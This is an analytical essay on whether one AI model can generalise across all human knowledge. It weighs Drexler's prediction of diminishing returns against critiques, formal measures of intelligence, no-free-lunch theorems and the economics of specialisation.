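# Can one AI system generalise across all human knowledge, and do the returns diminish?

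## What did Drexler claim about single systems and human knowledge?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems consist of a neural network that does a single job, such as reading chest X-rays. Others, including the large language models behind today's chatbots, use one network to answer questions about tax law, organic chemistry and medieval history. A general model is one trained network meant for use in every field, where a field is any area of knowledge or skill. A specialist model is a network trained or tuned for one field or a few. Researchers disagree about whether a general model can keep learning new fields without getting worse at old ones, or whether at some point it becomes cheaper or better to build several models.

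In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler predicted that trying to extend one system across all of human knowledge would bring diminishing returns, and he doubted that the idea had a clear meaning at that scale. Drexler is an engineer who became known for early work on nanotechnology and later joined the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. He made both remarks in section 38.5, which is three sentences long. The report is about 200 pages long and mostly concerns how very capable AI might arise without being a single autonomous agent.

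### The passage

Drexler opens Section 38.5 by describing the AI systems of the time as specialised. He thought this was obvious, writing that "Generality is a challenge, not a default."

Some systems generalise strongly, meaning that they perform well on cases unlike those in their training. Even for these systems, Drexler expected diminishing returns from trying to stretch one system's ability to generalise over everything that people know, because of its breadth and its "qualitative diversity". Diminishing returns are still gains, so a general model that keeps improving as its developers widen its training does not refute Drexler. Improvement that holds steady or speeds up as the fields multiply would count against his prediction. Slowing improvement would do little to support it unless specialist models slow down less.

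At the end of the passage, Drexler wrote that, given how training and computation work, it is "difficult to imagine what 'single-system generalization' could even mean on that scale", which is a weaker claim than calling the idea incoherent. This doubt fits a little awkwardly with the prediction of diminishing returns, because nobody can say what the returns to generalisation across all knowledge are, or whether they shrink, without knowing what such generalisation would be. The most charitable reading is probably that Drexler meant the prediction to hold for any meaning the phrase might turn out to have, and suspected that it had none.

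Drexler gave no measurement or formula for the diminishing returns. He also did not specify the returns, which could be accuracy, money or the number of tasks a system can do, or what would be added to produce them, which could be computation, training data or new fields. He appealed only to the nature of training and computation, and left the reader to work out the argument.

In Section 17 of the report, Drexler asked what it would mean to train a truly general system end to end, that is, as one piece, from raw inputs to final results. If the system must hold conversations, guide vehicles and do AI research, what inputs should it take, how should it be structured, what kinds of output should it give, and what score should training maximise so that it does all these tasks well? He also pointed to the limits of transfer, the improvement in one field that comes from training on another. Citing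 a 2017 paper by Teh and colleagues, he noted that transfer was hard even among similar games, and he saw no reason to expect a compelling advantage from learning radically different tasks in one undivided network. Extrapolating from games is a weak basis for a claim about all of human knowledge, but it is the closest thing to evidence he gave for his doubt.

In the report's overview, Drexler went further and wrote that limits of time, information and resources rule out universal competence, however good a system is at learning. This is hard to dispute, but it has little bearing on whether one system can generalise across all human knowledge, because universal competence covers much more than what people already know.

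### What training and computation involve

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in those operations, mostly weights that multiply the network's inputs, and they hold whatever the network has learned. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a whole common word or a piece of a rarer one. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

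Pretraining is the first stage of training and has usually been the largest. Developers run an enormous body of text through the network and have it predict each token from the tokens before it. After every batch of text an algorithm works out, for each parameter, which small change would have improved the predictions, and moves the parameter a little that way. The measure of error is the loss. For a text of T tokens it is

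L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | the tokens before t),

where the sum runs over all T tokens and p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A network that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. At one tenth the loss is about 2.30. Lower is better, but even a perfect model of a language could not reach zero on ordinary text, because most sentences can continue in more than one sensible way. The loss is also an average over the whole text. It can fall while predictions in some rarely discussed field do not improve at all.

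Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller and more selective set of examples, to fit the pretrained network to a use such as answering questions or drafting contracts. Many developers then add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score. The score may come from a human rater, from a second network that imitates human raters, or from a program that checks whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning is older than language models, and when Drexler wrote about it he had in mind mainly networks that learned to play games, move simulated bodies or design other networks.

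Developers count training computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, a common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

with N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. When the network makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations per token. Working out the corrections costs about twice that, another four. A model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

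These quantities let us state Drexler's appeal more precisely, though he did not spell it out himself. A network has a fixed number of parameters and its developers have a limited budget of FLOP, so all the fields in the training text must share both. If the fields have a lot in common (grammar, arithmetic, ways of weighing evidence), sharing matters little, since what the network learns in one field helps it in others. If they have little in common, learning a new field helps less with the others, or makes the network worse at them. Which is true is an empirical question, and in 2018 there was not much to measure it on.

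### AI systems from 2016 to 2018

The report began as a series of Google Docs that Drexler released between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among people working on AI safety. The systems he could examine were narrow. Recognising faces, classifying photographs and dividing scenes into objects took different networks, and playing Go, translating and predicting the properties of molecules each needed a different system. Drexler thought it would be surprising if any one architecture, or network layout, proved best for Go moves, faces and English-to-French translation, so he pictured general ability as many services that together cover a space of tasks.

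But his report also contains evidence in favour of single systems, from machine translation. Researchers at Google had trained one network on 12 language pairs. It had 278 million parameters, no more than their network for a single pair, and it came reasonably close to the best single-pair networks. Later multilingual models did better still. Inside the network, sentences with the same meaning had similar representations whatever language they came from, which Drexler took as a sign that the network encoded meaning in a way largely independent of language. This evidence is perhaps not very strong, because languages describe the same world and a good translation keeps the meaning fixed, so they have much more in common than fields such as contract law and organic chemistry.

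Drexler accepted that one system might hold very broad knowledge in the service of one task. He argued, for example, that a translation service would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. He expected training to place such knowledge in partly separate modules with soft boundaries, so that a module for chemistry textbooks could draw on models trained on mathematics. His doubt in Section 38.5 concerned only a single system that would do well at every kind of task in every field.

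The word "system" is still ambiguous, though. Immediately after the passage, Drexler described a translation network in which a managing component sends fragments of sentences to a few small "expert" networks out of a pool of thousands. The experts had come to specialise during training, without the developers assigning their roles. Most people would call this one system, even though it divides the work among specialised parts.

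### Comprehensive AI services

The doubt about single systems supports the report's main proposal. Many writers on AI risk had pictured advanced AI as an agent with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system that has every ability, pursues goals in the world and rewrites itself to become more capable. Drexler instead proposed comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. An AI service is what a user or a program calls to get a task done, whatever models and tools lie behind it. Rohin Shah (2019), an AI safety researcher who wrote a summary under the report's own title, defined a service more narrowly, as a system that delivers bounded results for some task with bounded resources and in bounded time. High-level services call on lower-level ones, as an aircraft-design service might call on one that models airflow. The most important service develops new services. It interprets a request,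 asks for clarification, suggests ways to meet the request, builds and tests a system, monitors it in use and upgrades it. When no existing service can handle a task, the development service supplies one that can, perhaps by training a new network or combining old ones. The collection as a whole can then take on any task, although no member of it can. Drexler summarised this in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides for a workshop in January 2019, by saying that the "C" (comprehensive) in CAIS does the work of the "G" (general) in AGI.

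Shah accepted much of this but disagreed about single systems. He thought the history of deep learning showed that a network trained end to end beats a structured assembly of parts wherever such training is possible. This had happened in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be happening in robotics. He expected services to come first, because structured approaches need less computation. Well-integrated systems would then gradually replace them once there was enough computation, data and model capacity. Drexler disagreed. In emails that Shah quoted, he argued that unified agents seem efficient only because hiding the mechanism in an opaque box creates an illusion of simplicity.

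Part of this dispute is about integration within a task rather than breadth. End-to-end training could be the best method for each individual task even if a single network were a poor way to do all of them. Shah's examples came from separate areas of AI, each with its own networks, so in 2019 they showed that integration worked well within a task but provided little evidence about integration across fields.

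### What changed after the report

A month after the report appeared, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, a language model pretrained on text from the web. In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler (2023) conceded that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but a single general technology now provided translation, summaries, conversation, answers to medical questions and computer code. One of his arguments against AGI agents had been that packing every ability into one agent adds complexity without reward. He now wrote that language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)".

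He conceded less about the chapter that contains section 38.5. He granted that single models provided diverse capabilities, but said that people putting them to practical use were chaining them with tools and other models, which was consistent with his argument. He added that developers still adapted general models to particular tasks through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompts, and got better performance and cheaper models as a result. He did not revisit the sentence about diminishing returns. ChatGPT wrote the first drafts of the chapter summaries in that essay.

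A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum was harsher about the omission. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, faults it for neglecting foundation models, the large pretrained networks that developers adapt to many uses. The critic thought the report gave the impression that somebody would train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy, but allowed that Drexler may not have intended this. Drexler's passages on translation and on soft boundaries between modules suggest that he did not. The complaint still seems fair as a point about emphasis, because little in the report would have led a reader to expect one network to take over so many services so soon.

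Drexler has maintained his general position. In the subtitle of a June 2025 essay in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, he describes even the generalist's role as a specialised one.

When Drexler expressed his doubt in 2019, the kind of system it concerned hardly existed. A single pretrained network now answers questions in law, medicine and programming, and developers have trained many such networks, of different sizes and on different mixtures of text. Researchers can therefore measure how training on another field, or with more computation, changes a network's performance, and compare the result with what several specialist models achieve using the same amount of computation.

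## What would count as one system generalising across all knowledge?

Drexler found it hard to imagine what "single-system generalization" could mean at the scale of all human knowledge, perhaps because it can mean too many things. "One system", "generalising" and "diminishing returns" each have several reasonable meanings, and his prediction is trivially true, plainly false or worth testing depending on which meanings a reader picks.

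### What is one system?

On a strict reading, one system is a single trained network with one set of weights. On a looser reading, one system can include several models produced by one training process. For example, a developer might pretrain a network, copy it, and train one copy further on medicine and the other on law. The copies would differ but share most of their training. On the loosest reading, a whole AI service is one system, however many models it uses.

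Drexler cannot have counted a whole service as one system, because his own comprehensive collection of services would then qualify, and he thought such a collection could take on any task. He also doubted how much the strict reading settles. In his view, putting an inherently divided task into a single black box only reproduces the divisions inside the box, where nobody can see them. A network that handles both organic chemistry and financial management might therefore contain largely separate parts for the two. If so, one set of weights is compatible with much of what Drexler believed about specialisation, and the open question is whether one network can hold all the parts without losing anything.

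### What is generalising?

Coverage is how much of the existing knowledge across all fields a system can state or use correctly. An examiner could measure it by listing the fields, sampling questions from each, and marking the answers. The result depends heavily on how the questions are sampled. A system can do well on the questions people usually ask while knowing almost nothing about most obscure subjects, but those subjects dominate the test if every recorded fact is equally likely to be selected.

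To test for transfer, an experimenter trains two networks of the same size on the same chemistry text, trains one of them on law as well, and compares their answers to new chemistry questions. If the experimenter equalised the total amount of text instead of the amount of chemistry, the network trained on law would see less chemistry, and the result would mix the effect of learning law with the effect of practising chemistry less.

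A system can also learn a field that was absent from its training, using limited material. This ability, acquisition, is close to what Drexler meant by general intelligence, a capacity to learn and apply "an indefinitely broad range of knowledge and capabilities". To test it, an experimenter could give the system one textbook on an unfamiliar field and then ask questions that the book does not answer outright. Training text now includes much of the web, so it is hard to be sure that any real field is absent. An invented field, such as a fictional legal code with its own case law, may be safer.

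Integration means combining knowledge from several fields in one piece of work. A patent dispute over a drug, for example, requires both chemistry and law. A system that answers the chemical and legal questions correctly when they are asked separately, but mishandles the whole case, has failed at integration. Drexler expected integration to need little shared knowledge. He thought the knowledge needed to manage the development of a chemical-processing plant overlaps only slightly with what the chemists and engineers know.

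A system can have one of these abilities without the others. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, described a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one in its memory. With unlimited training data, such a table could master any video game, but it would fail in any situation unlike those in its memory. Chollet concluded that skill alone is no evidence of generalisation, because developers can increase it as much as they like by adding data or built-in knowledge.

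### What are diminishing returns?

Returns could diminish in the sense that each additional unit of computation improves a model less than the one before. Gains in coverage must eventually shrink in this way, because no system can answer more than 100% of the questions. But a specialist model faces the same limit in its own field, so this kind of slowdown isn't specific to broad models.

They could also diminish as developers add fields at a fixed budget. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model's score in a field is the square root of the computation spent on it, and that fields neither help nor hinder one another. If a budget C is spread evenly over n fields, then

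score in each field = √(C/n), and total score = n × √(C/n) = √(nC).

Going from one field to four doubles the total and halves the score in each field. Doubling the total again takes sixteen fields, so each new field adds less than the last. Four specialist models that split the same budget C get C/4 each and reach exactly the same scores as the general model. These diminishing returns are therefore no reason to build several models, even though they look like what Drexler predicted.

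The results would favour specialist models if the general model did worse than a set of specialists that together used the same computation, and fell further behind as the number of fields grew. In the illustration, this happens only if interference, a loss of performance in one field caused by training on another, outweighs transfer. Someone who needs only one field might prefer to compare the general model with a specialist that used all the computation on that field. The general model will usually do worse in that comparison, but it is the wrong comparison for someone who needs all the fields.

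### Five cases

A dense model counts as one system on any of these readings. The other common designs are less clear.

| | One set of weights? | One training process? | One service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mixture-of-experts model | Yes, but each token uses only part of it | Yes | Yes |
| Split models behind a router | No | Only if they began as copies of one network | Yes |
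| Model with a search tool | Yes, but much of the knowledge is outside it | Yes, for the model itself | Yes |
| Many copies of one model | Yes, running many times over | Yes | Yes, if users address the group as a whole |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only selected parameters on each token, whereas a dense model uses all of them. Drexler cited an early translation network of this kind as evidence that AI systems divide labour. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, similarly treat the design as a sign that fields compete when they must share the same parameters. But developers train the parts together and release them as one model. People who count each set of weights as one system will therefore credit these models' success to single systems, while people who require every parameter to work on every field will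 credit it to specialisation, even though both groups agree on how well the models perform.

With split models, a router decides which model handles each input, and the service covers whatever its models cover between them. Training one model after the split does not improve the others, though copies of one pretrained network keep any transfer that happened before the split. Integration is probably the weak point, because the drug patent case has to go to the law model, to the chemistry model, or back and forth between them.

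A search tool can greatly raise a model's coverage without changing its weights. The same model might fail most questions about obscure case law without the tool, so whether the system counts as general depends on whether the documents are part of it. Search also allows a shallow kind of acquisition, since the model can read about an unfamiliar field when a question comes up. But reading does not change the weights, so the model starts from the same place next time unless it is trained further or something stores what it found.

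Running many copies of one model adds computation and working memory, but every copy knows the same things, so coverage should barely change except where one copy catches another's mistakes. Chollet remarks in a footnote that pooling people, or giving them outside resources, makes them incrementally more general but still far from universal. Identical copies may well gain less from pooling than people do, because people usually have different educations.

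### Services as tiles

In section 39 of his report, Drexler described an alternative in which no single network needs to cover everything. He pictured tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region, like a tile, and a more general service covers a larger one. The gaps between tiles are tasks that no service can do yet.

Embeddings could supply the positions. An embedding is a list of numbers with which a network represents an image, a sentence or a product, and training gives similar things similar lists. A common measure of nearness between two such lists, u and v, is their cosine similarity,

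cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of u as a vector. The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction, and close to 0 for almost any two random directions in a space of many dimensions. Drexler suggested training the embeddings of tasks and services together, so that a request would land near the services that handle it well. Its position could reflect whether it involved vision or language, what sort of scene or text it concerned, what form the output should take and how fast the answer had to come. The search itself was already practical. Drexler cited an algorithm that found 100 near neighbours among more than 10 million vectors in milliseconds on one processor, and Alibaba was using it to recommend products.

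When no existing service can handle a request, a service that develops new ones takes over. Drexler treated this service as broad but slow, because it needs data, computation and time before anything it builds can first be used. He also imagined AI research services, broader and slower still, that would look for new architectures and training methods when the usual ones failed. The collection of services as a whole would then cover the range of tasks and acquire new abilities, and the breadth of any one model would matter less.

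This shows that a collection of limited systems could be general, but it doesn't settle how large the tiles should be. A general model is a very large tile. Whether developers should build a few large tiles or many small ones depends on which costs less for the same quality of work, which was the original question. Matching by nearness also works best for a task that fits inside one tile. The drug patent case spans two, so a higher-level service has to break it up before matching can begin.

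Drexler described the use of one service by many others as a form of transfer learning. This is a loose use of the term, because sharing a service does not improve it. If ten services call on one translation service, they do not each need to train their own translator, but the translation service does not get better at translation or at anything else.

### Two formal measures of generality

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, tried to define intelligence for any possible machine. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with an informal definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formal version an agent π receives observations and rewards from an environment μ and chooses actions in response. Its universal intelligence is

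Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 20-bit description counts about a thousandth as much as one with a 10-bit description.

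Narrow systems score low under these weights. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, performs very well in one fairly complex environment and badly almost everywhere else, so its universal intelligence is very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, takes the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The crude agent ranks higher because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

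This definition of generality is exact, but it fits human knowledge awkwardly. An environment that tests contract law or organic chemistry needs a long description, so it would presumably carry very little weight, and an agent could score well while knowing nothing about either subject. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score especially highly, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. The weighting rests on Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to relying on that principle here, but welcomes the emphasis on performance across many environments. Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged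 that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test.

Under the definition, an agent is anything that turns a history of observations and rewards into actions. A router with a thousand specialist models behind it therefore counts as one agent, just as a dense network does.

Chollet thought it a mistake to aim for universal intelligence. He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns new skills within a given scope of tasks, allowing for the knowledge it starts with (its priors), its experience and how much generalisation the tasks demand. If two systems have the same priors and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither could anticipate, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. The evaluator chooses the scope, and Chollet thought human tasks were the only scope that researchers could yet assess meaningfully. Even people are specialised.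 They are good at finding short routes between points on a map, for example, but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route.

He also separated the intelligent system from the skill program it produces. During training, the system writes a program for the task, receives feedback and tries again. The evaluator then freezes the final program and tests it on new situations without the system's help. If the task is a video game, the intelligent system is the algorithm that trains a network, and the skill program is the trained network.

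It is unclear how to apply this to a language model. If the intelligent system is the whole training procedure, then the trained model is only a skill program, however excellent its coverage, and the procedure may be quite inefficient because it needed so much text. But a trained model can also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. An evaluator who treats the model itself as the intelligent system will count its pretraining as priors and measure only how fast it learns from there, so a model that looks poor under the first approach could look good under this one.

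Chollet's definition seems more useful for Drexler's question, because an evaluator can declare all human knowledge to be the scope. But Chollet designed a set of visual puzzles to measure skill acquisition, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark tied so closely to one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead. Neither definition measures how much human knowledge a system already has. Legg and Hutter attributed the ability to deal with a hard problem immediately to experience rather than intelligence, and Chollet's definition excludes skill that comes from the quantity of training data. A model that had absorbed every textbook but could learn nothing further would be extremely useful, yet it would rate low under both definitions.

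### Does a theorem rule out a universal learner?

Some writers think that mathematics settles the matter against general systems. They usually cite the "no free lunch" theorems, of which the best-known version comes from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. It concerns search. There is a finite set of points, each with a cost, and a problem f assigns a cost to every point. An algorithm looks at one point after another, choosing each new point on the basis of the costs it has seen so far. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any number of steps m, and any sequence of costs d,

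Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over every possible problem f. It follows that all algorithms perform equally well on average. An algorithm that looks for the highest point by climbing does no better than one that descends, and neither does better than random search.

For example, three points, each with a cost of 0 or 1, make eight possible problems. Once an algorithm has seen two of the costs, two problems remain possible, one with a 0 at the last point and one with a 1. If all eight problems were equally likely, no algorithm could use the first two costs to predict the third better than chance.

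The theorem gives every conceivable problem the same weight, and Wolpert and Macready accepted that the problems people actually face are not spread so evenly. But they warned that the structure of real problems has to match the algorithm, and that without knowing what that structure is, nobody has grounds for preferring one algorithm to another. They also showed that the result holds under some uneven weightings.

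Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue against any definition of AGI that covers everything computable. They add a simpler argument that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. They report that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

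They are probably right about the sliver, but Drexler's claim is about human knowledge, which lies entirely inside it. There are finitely many fields, and people have already learned every one of them with brains of broadly the same design. The theorem is also about learning algorithms, and one algorithm can train a single general model or a thousand specialists. At most, it is evidence against using one training method for everything. It doesn't show whether one set of weights could hold the results. It also doesn't show that returns diminish, since it treats all algorithms alike.

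Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, go further and argue that real problems share a structure that neural networks happen to suit. Nearly all possible data are incompressible. Fewer than one in a million bit strings of a given length have a description at least 21 bits shorter than the string itself. But real datasets compress easily, and Goldblum and colleagues think this is because simple rules generate much of their content.

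They then tested whether networks favour simple patterns even outside the field they were designed for. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained small networks designed for photographs on these images. The tables had none of the spatial structure that such networks exploit, but the networks still predicted new cases well. In another experiment they measured the probabilities that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, gave to number sequences produced by short arithmetic formulas. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas got more complex. Untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights also favoured simple sequences.

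This partly answers Wolpert and Macready's warning, because it identifies the structure and shows that the networks match it. How far it supports a single system depends on what counts as one system. In the experiment with tables, the same kind of network learned different subjects, but no single network had to learn them all. Goldblum and colleagues also built a learner that did well on both small and large collections of images by combining two networks, with a penalty that favoured the simpler one. They call the result a single learner, though Drexler could reasonably call it two specialists and a rule for weighting them.

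Much human knowledge also doesn't follow from any simple rule. A preference for simple patterns may help a network learn grammar or mechanics from fewer examples, but it helps little with the date of a treaty or the wording of a statute, which the network has to store or look up.

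## Does the case for human specialisation carry over to machines?

Drexler's own case for many systems doesn't depend on a theorem. In Section 38 of his Future of Humanity Institute report, he argued from the way people divide work among themselves. The argument has four premises:

1. Organisations do things that no individual could, because their members have different knowledge and do different jobs.
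2. Many blocks of specialised knowledge depend little on one another, so different people can learn them at the same time. Drexler's examples were organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations.
3. Day-to-day work in these fields separates in the same way, and the people who coordinate it need only a little of what the specialists know.
4. Similar considerations apply to machine learning.

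He concluded that broad AI capabilities would come from narrower systems that learn and work in parallel, with other systems to coordinate them.

The first three premises are fairly easy to accept, but they give no reason to keep the fields apart in a machine. If chemistry and accounting have little to do with each other, a network gains little by learning both, but it may also lose little as long as it has room for both. The argument therefore works only if putting many fields into one system has some drawback. The fourth premise, which Drexler stated in a single clause, has to establish that drawback.

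His point that a black box reproduces the division of labour inside itself is a good argument for systems that people can inspect. On the question of returns, though, it seems to support a single general system, because a network that divides labour internally gets the benefits of specialisation without anyone building separate systems.

### Why people specialise

Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits the division of labour. Becker and Murphy argued in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992) that the cost of coordinating specialists usually limits it more.

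In their model, a product requires many tasks, and output is only as high as output on the worst-performed task. All workers start out identical. Each has one unit of time, which goes partly on learning skills and partly on using them. If a team of n people divides the tasks equally, each person has n times as long for each task as somebody who does everything alone. Output per person is then

B = A × H^γ × n^θ,

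where A is a constant, H is general knowledge, γ measures how much general knowledge helps people acquire skills, and θ measures how much extra training time improves a skill. If θ is 0.5, for example, the members of a team of four each produce twice as much as they would alone.

Coordination costs also rise with the size of the team, because people shirk, exploit their colleagues' dependence on them, or misunderstand one another. Net output per person is B(H, n) − C(n), where C is the coordination cost per member, and a team is the best size when another member would add as much to C as to B. More general knowledge raises the gain from another member, so specialisation should increase as knowledge grows. Becker and Murphy cite doctors, of whom probably no more than 15% were specialists in the nineteenth century, whereas over 75% of American doctors had specialised by the time of the paper.

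In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, measured how growing knowledge affects inventors. He starts from the fact that people are born knowing almost nothing and learn slowly, so each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors can study for longer, or learn a narrower area and rely on colleagues for the rest.

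Jones found signs of both in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose 35%, from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technological categories he examined. Inventors' average age at their first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone also became less likely to switch fields between one patent and the next.

The age figures are less reliable than the others, since Jones found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and these weren't a random sample. Cheaper communication could also have led to larger teams, since it would lower coordination costs in Becker and Murphy's model, but it wouldn't explain why inventors started later.

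He also compared fields by depth of knowledge, which he estimated by counting the earlier patents that each new one cited, directly or through chains of citations. Inventors in deeper fields worked in larger teams and specialised more, but did not start any later. Jones's explanation is that people won't spend many more years studying for one field than for another that pays equally well, so in a deeper field they learn a narrower part of it.

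### Which of these reasons apply to a network?

Much of the pressure on Jones's inventors to specialise comes from the length of a human life. Networks don't have this limit, because developers can train one on far more text than anybody could read and use more processors to finish sooner. Drexler noted in Section 16 of his report that more computation can shorten a network's training, whereas a thousand brains cannot shorten one person's education. Learning many fields in parallel therefore doesn't require many separate systems.

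Machines also avoid the repeated training that humans need. Every child has to learn elementary mathematics afresh, which Drexler estimated takes millions of person-years every year. Developers can copy a trained network just by downloading it, so they can spread the cost of training over all the copies.

This matters a lot in Becker and Murphy's model, where specialists do better because time spent learning one skill can't be spent learning another. If one long training run gives every copy of a system every skill, a copy that only answers chemistry questions is no better at chemistry than one that also answers legal questions. The benefit B then no longer depends on the team size n. Becker and Murphy point out that in this case the most efficient team has one member, if coordination costs rise with team size. Section 16 of Drexler's report therefore undermines Section 38.

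Becker and Murphy note that more people take joint degrees in economics and law than in economics and medicine, because a medical degree requires a much larger investment. If one person could take the medical degree and pass the knowledge on to everyone else, we would expect far more doctors who are also economists.

A network's capacity is limited, though, so B may still depend on n to some extent. If fields must share a fixed number of parameters, a network that has learned only chemistry may be better at it than one that has learned many fields. Goldfeder and colleagues compare this with biology, where an organism that improves in one niche often gets worse in others, so natural selection tends to favour specialised designs. Developers can add parameters much more easily than a species can evolve a larger brain, but enlarging a dense model to hold law, for example, increases the computation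 it needs for chemistry questions too.

A theorem in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a specialist can beat a general model in a field only if the general model's loss there is above the lowest possible. This excess loss can never be negative, and the model's overall excess loss is a weighted average of its excess losses in the separate fields. If the overall figure is zero, the excess loss in every field must also be zero, and no specialist can do better in any of them. Real models always have some excess loss, and the theorem doesn't establish how much they have or what it would take to reduce it.

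Recent studies disagree on whether specialised models outperform general ones. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) tested robot-control networks on 100 tasks. A bank of networks, each trained on some of the tasks, succeeded in 40.60% of attempts, against 27.20% for a single network trained on all of them. It is unclear how much of the difference came from specialisation, because the researchers had also used earlier tests to choose which network handled each task and how it ran. Among language models, *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026) found that specialists typically did no better in their own fields than general models with the same architecture. The results may differ because the single robot network failed almost three times out of four, which left specialists plenty of room to improve on it.

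Language models also have a limited context window, the amount of text they can work on at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as one reason to split long jobs among several agents (programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps). But these agents could all be copies of one general model. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) suggests that copies with identical parameters might settle into a stable division of labour because their memories differ, though this is still a hypothesis.

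*Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a market of AI agents in which a generalist, handling many kinds of subtask, failed to take over. Repeated feedback sharpened the specialists' instructions, but it made the generalist's longer and more cautious without making the generalist more competitive. This is evidence for giving agents narrow roles and instructions, but much weaker evidence for training a different network for each role.

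The need to communicate makes divided work harder for machines as well as people, which is a reason against dividing it. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) found that splitting problems among several agents that hadn't been trained to collaborate could make the results worse. Models have improved since then, and training them to collaborate may reduce this loss, but a single general model avoids it.

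Somebody also has to choose the right specialist. Becker and Murphy observe that most paediatricians don't specialise in particular diseases, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several doctors. A router faces a similar difficulty when a user describes a problem without knowing which field it belongs to.

### Do large tasks divide cleanly?

Shah later refined his objection that networks trained end to end tend to beat structured systems. He thought that for any task there is some level of data, model capacity and computation above which the end-to-end system does better, and that this level is higher for harder tasks. At any time, structured systems would handle the most complex tasks, and single networks would gradually take these over while people found harder ones for structured systems. Shah limited the claim to cases like those in training,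 and accepted that a structured system would cope better with unfamiliar ones. He suspected that people break large tasks into parts because their brains and experience are limited, which is close to Jones's account of inventors.

Drexler replied that tasks as different as driving and conversation don't share one set of inputs, outputs and standards of success. Pretraining has since supplied a common set, at least for text, but this doesn't show that one network will do every written task well.

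Drexler also argued that a system trained on one task would miss things that matter to that task. Children rarely chase balls on roads but often do on playgrounds, so a driving system trained only on roads might not learn what a child with a ball is likely to do. He thought the driving system should use a separate model of human behaviour, developed in many settings. But the example supports broad training at least as well, because a network trained on both roads and playgrounds would have plenty of examples of children chasing balls to learn from.

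Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether complex tasks can be divided at all. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), his example was writing the post itself. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He objected to modules only if people had to specify or understand their roles, because he expected training to find better divisions than people could design.

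Ngo's second point was that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of their tasks, so if many services need similar faculties, it would probably be more efficient to build those faculties once in a single system. This directly challenges the second premise. Facts about organic chemistry may be useless in financial management, but both fields require arithmetic, careful reading and some ability to notice when an answer makes no sense.

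Drexler gave a partial reply in his emails to Shah. He argued that skills such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek have few direct links because of the tasks themselves, rather than the limits of human minds. Shah attributed this to human limits but said he didn't know how to argue the point further. Drexler's examples are unusually far apart. Statistics, epidemiology and health economics have much more in common, and the shared faculties Ngo describes could connect distant fields even when their facts do not.

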